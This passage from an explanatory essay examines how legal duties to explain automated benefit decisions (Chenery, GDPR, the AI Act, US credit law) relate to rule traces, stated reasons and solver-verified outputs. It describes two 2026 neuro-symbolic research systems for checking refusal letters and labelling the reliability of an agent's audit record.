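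Courts apply a different rule to federal agencies, judging a challenged decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule is named after SEC v. Chenery Corp., in which the Supreme Court in 1943 sent an order back to the Securities and Exchange Commission because the commission's stated grounds didn't support it. The Court applied the rule again in 2020, in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California. The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation people who were brought to the country as children, saying the programme was illegal. Nine months later, a new secretary offered further reasons, which the Court declined to consider. An agency may expand on its original reasons, but to rely on new ones it must make a new decision.

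The rule limits how an agency can use a post-hoc explanation. Suppose a federal agency refused a claim because of income and then, when the claimant sued, produced a solver's proof that a missed deadline also required refusal. A court should disregard the proof, even if it is valid.

However, the rule doesn't guarantee that the original reasons were the real ones. Courts usually accept an agency's statement of its reasons, so a letter that cited income and omitted the note could satisfy Chenery while failing the CJEU's standard. A person who wins may also get only a new decision. After the 1943 case, the commission reached the same result with new reasoning, and the Court upheld it in 1947. State agencies run food assistance and their decisions go to state hearings, where state law determines whether a similar rule applies.

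None of these laws was written with the three kinds of explanation in mind, so every judgment in the following table is an inference.

| Duty | Rule trace | Stated reasons | Verified output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the procedure actually applied | Probably enough if put in plain words, with an account of how the agent read the file | Enough only if they match the real procedure, which the agency may be unable to show | Probably not enough, because a proof needn't describe how the agent decided |
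| AI Act: explain the system's role and the main elements | Gives the main elements, but someone must add the role | Possibly enough, if accurate | Gives the rule and facts, but not the role |
| US credit law: give the specific factors considered | Probably enough | Enough only if faithful | Not enough if the lender decided on other grounds |
| Chenery: rely on reasons given at the time | Enough if the agency relied on it when it decided | Enough if the agency adopted them when it decided | Enough only if the agency relied on the proof when it decided |

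### Testing a refusal letter against the rules

A letter can also misapply the benefits rules themselves. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system to detect this in CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. It tests the reasons in the county's letter and doesn't examine how the county reached its decision, so it works the same way whether a caseworker, a rule engine or a language model made it. It has four steps:

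1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the state's CalFresh regulations into formal rules. Each rule keeps a reference to the clause it came from.
2. The same model translates the reason given in the letter, using the same vocabulary.
3. A program extracts the facts, such as income and household size, from the record of an appeal hearing.
4. A solver tests whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small group of conflicting rules and the clauses behind them.

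A conflict means that the reason doesn't justify the decision under the encoded rules. The decision itself may still be right on another ground.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla follow one real case through the system. In 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone that his benefits would stop because his gross income exceeded the limit. Every two weeks, he earned 336 dollars and received 900 dollars in unemployment benefit. The county multiplied both amounts by 2.167, the average number of two-week periods in a month, to get a monthly total of 2,678.41 dollars. The solver found the letter consistent with the regulations.

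The system compared his income with a limit of 2,082 dollars. The county's calculation lists the maximum as 1,354 dollars, and according to the hearing decision, the higher limit is for households with a special eligibility status. His income was over both limits, so the choice of limit made no difference to him, but it would matter a great deal to someone with an income between the two, such as 1,700 dollars.

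The hearing record also shows that he accepted the amounts but disputed counting unemployment benefit as income, because somebody had told him it wouldn't count. The regulations do count it, and the county won. The letter had passed the solver's check, even though the reason it gave, that his income was too high, didn't address his question. Because he had asked for a hearing in time, he kept receiving benefits until the decision, but he acknowledged that he might have to repay them. A letter that listed both sources of income and cited the clause on unemployment benefit might have spared him that risk.

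### How much the CalFresh test shows

The researchers tested the system on 50 appeal cases, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. To include faulty explanations, they made a second version of every case by reversing the decision and keeping the reason. The man in San Diego, for example, became eligible because his income exceeded the limit. The system correctly classified every case in four of the five categories and 90 per cent of cases in the student category.

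These faults are much cruder than those a household is likely to face, since no county would approve a claim on the grounds that the applicant earned too much. The test shows that the solver detects a reversed outcome, but it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that formal checking reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers, because it included no reasonable-looking explanations with known faults.

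The system was less precise about which clause was involved. The researchers measured this with F1, which equals 1 only if the system returns exactly the right clauses. The scores were 0.83 for citizenship, 0.79 for residency, 0.72 for resources, 0.64 for student status and 0.51 for income. They report that the expected clause was consistently among those returned. If so, a score of 0.51 means that the system returned about three clauses for a typical income case, including the right one. That would still be useful to a lawyer, who could read three clauses in a few minutes.

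The system could easily miss the error in the refused claim. If it took the income from the agent's record, 5,200 dollars would be over the limit and the letter would pass. It might pass even with the correct income, because the income rule in the worked example runs in one direction only:

$$\text{income} > \text{limit} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not eligible}$$

At an income of 2,600 dollars the condition is false, so the rule requires nothing and a refusal doesn't contradict it. The solver would find a conflict only if another rule required a grant, or if it treated the letter's claim that income exceeds the limit as a fact and compared it with the 2,600 dollars.

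Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge other limits. Formal rules can't capture every discretionary judgment in welfare law, errors in translating a letter carry over into the result, and the test used cases that depended on a single clause. Because one conflict can have several minimal sets of clauses, the clauses the solver returns aren't necessarily the ones the agency broke. No agency has used the system yet, but Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest that agencies could run it before sending letters and that lawyers could use it to prepare appeals. Checking letters before they go out seems more promising, because an agency could correct a letter before anyone lost benefits.

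### A record that labels its own reliability

A household's adviser may need to know how the agent read the file, which rules applied and what anyone checked. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) propose combining all three in one layered explanation. They write about quality control in drug manufacturing. If a raw material is contaminated, for example, staff must classify the problem, investigate it and approve a remedy in a fixed order, and the investigator can't approve the remedy.

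In their design, a formal model of the process determines which steps the agent may take next, and a language model does the reading and judging within each step. Another layer of software checks the language model's output before the process moves on. An auditor could then ask three questions, each with its own source:

- The process trace shows why the agent carried out a step at that point.
- The model's evidence and rationale show what it considered and how it says it reached its judgment.
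- The validation record shows whether the output met the formal requirements.

Rombach and colleagues want each part labeled with its reliability. They consider the process trace faithful by construction and the model's rationale a reconstruction that may not match the model's computation, so a reader shouldn't trust the two equally.

The record below, with invented entries and labels, applies their idea to the refused claim. The agent uses a language model to read the file and a rule engine to decide.

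| Line | Layer | Entry | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process trace | The agent decided the claim after the application form and pay slip had arrived | Guaranteed by the process model, if the log is complete |
| 2 | Process trace | Rules R1, R2 and R3 fired, and the claim was refused | Guaranteed, and anyone with the rules can replay it |
| 3 | Evidence | Pay slip: "1,200 dollars every two weeks" | Copied from the file |
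| 4 | Evidence | Recorded fact: pay period = weekly | The model's reading, which nobody has confirmed |
| 5 | Evidence | The model also read a caseworker's note urging refusal | Logged, but its effect is untested |
| 6 | Rationale | "The household is paid weekly, so its income is too high." | The model's own account, which may be unfaithful |
| 7 | Validation | "Weekly" is a permitted value for the pay period | Checked for form only |
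| 8 | Validation | Refusal follows from the rules and recorded facts | Proved, but only if line 4 is true |
| 9 | Validation | The recorded pay period matches the pay slip | Not checked |

Line 4 reveals the error because it conflicts with the pay slip in line 3. Lines 2 and 8 are the most reliable entries, but they don't help find the error because both depend on line 4. The labels help by directing the adviser to line 4, an unconfirmed reading, instead of the proof.

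Line 7 shows why checking the form of an answer isn't enough. Rombach and colleagues make the same point about their own design, where a model could produce a perfectly formatted but factually wrong severity rating. They also concede that the most valuable checks, such as whether a remedy addresses the root cause of a problem, need judgment that formal methods can't supply. Comparing a pay period with a pay slip is much easier. The agency could set up its process model to stop the agent from sending a refusal until a person has completed line 9.

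Line 5 would stay "untested" until the agency reran the claim without the note. Until then, the adviser can learn from the record, but not from the refusal letter, that the note exists and that nobody knows whether it affected the decision.

The proposal comes from a position paper and has not yet been shown to be feasible. It assumes that an organisation already has an accurate formal model of its process, which is common in drug manufacturing but not everywhere, and the paper acknowledges that the extra complexity may not be worthwhile for low-risk decisions. Nobody has shown that labels like these would help a caseworker or hearing officer find the right line.

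A nine-line record is also probably too much for the household, because the CJEU requires a concise explanation. The three-sentence letter contains the facts the household needs to correct its recorded income. The adviser would need the full record to ask about the note.
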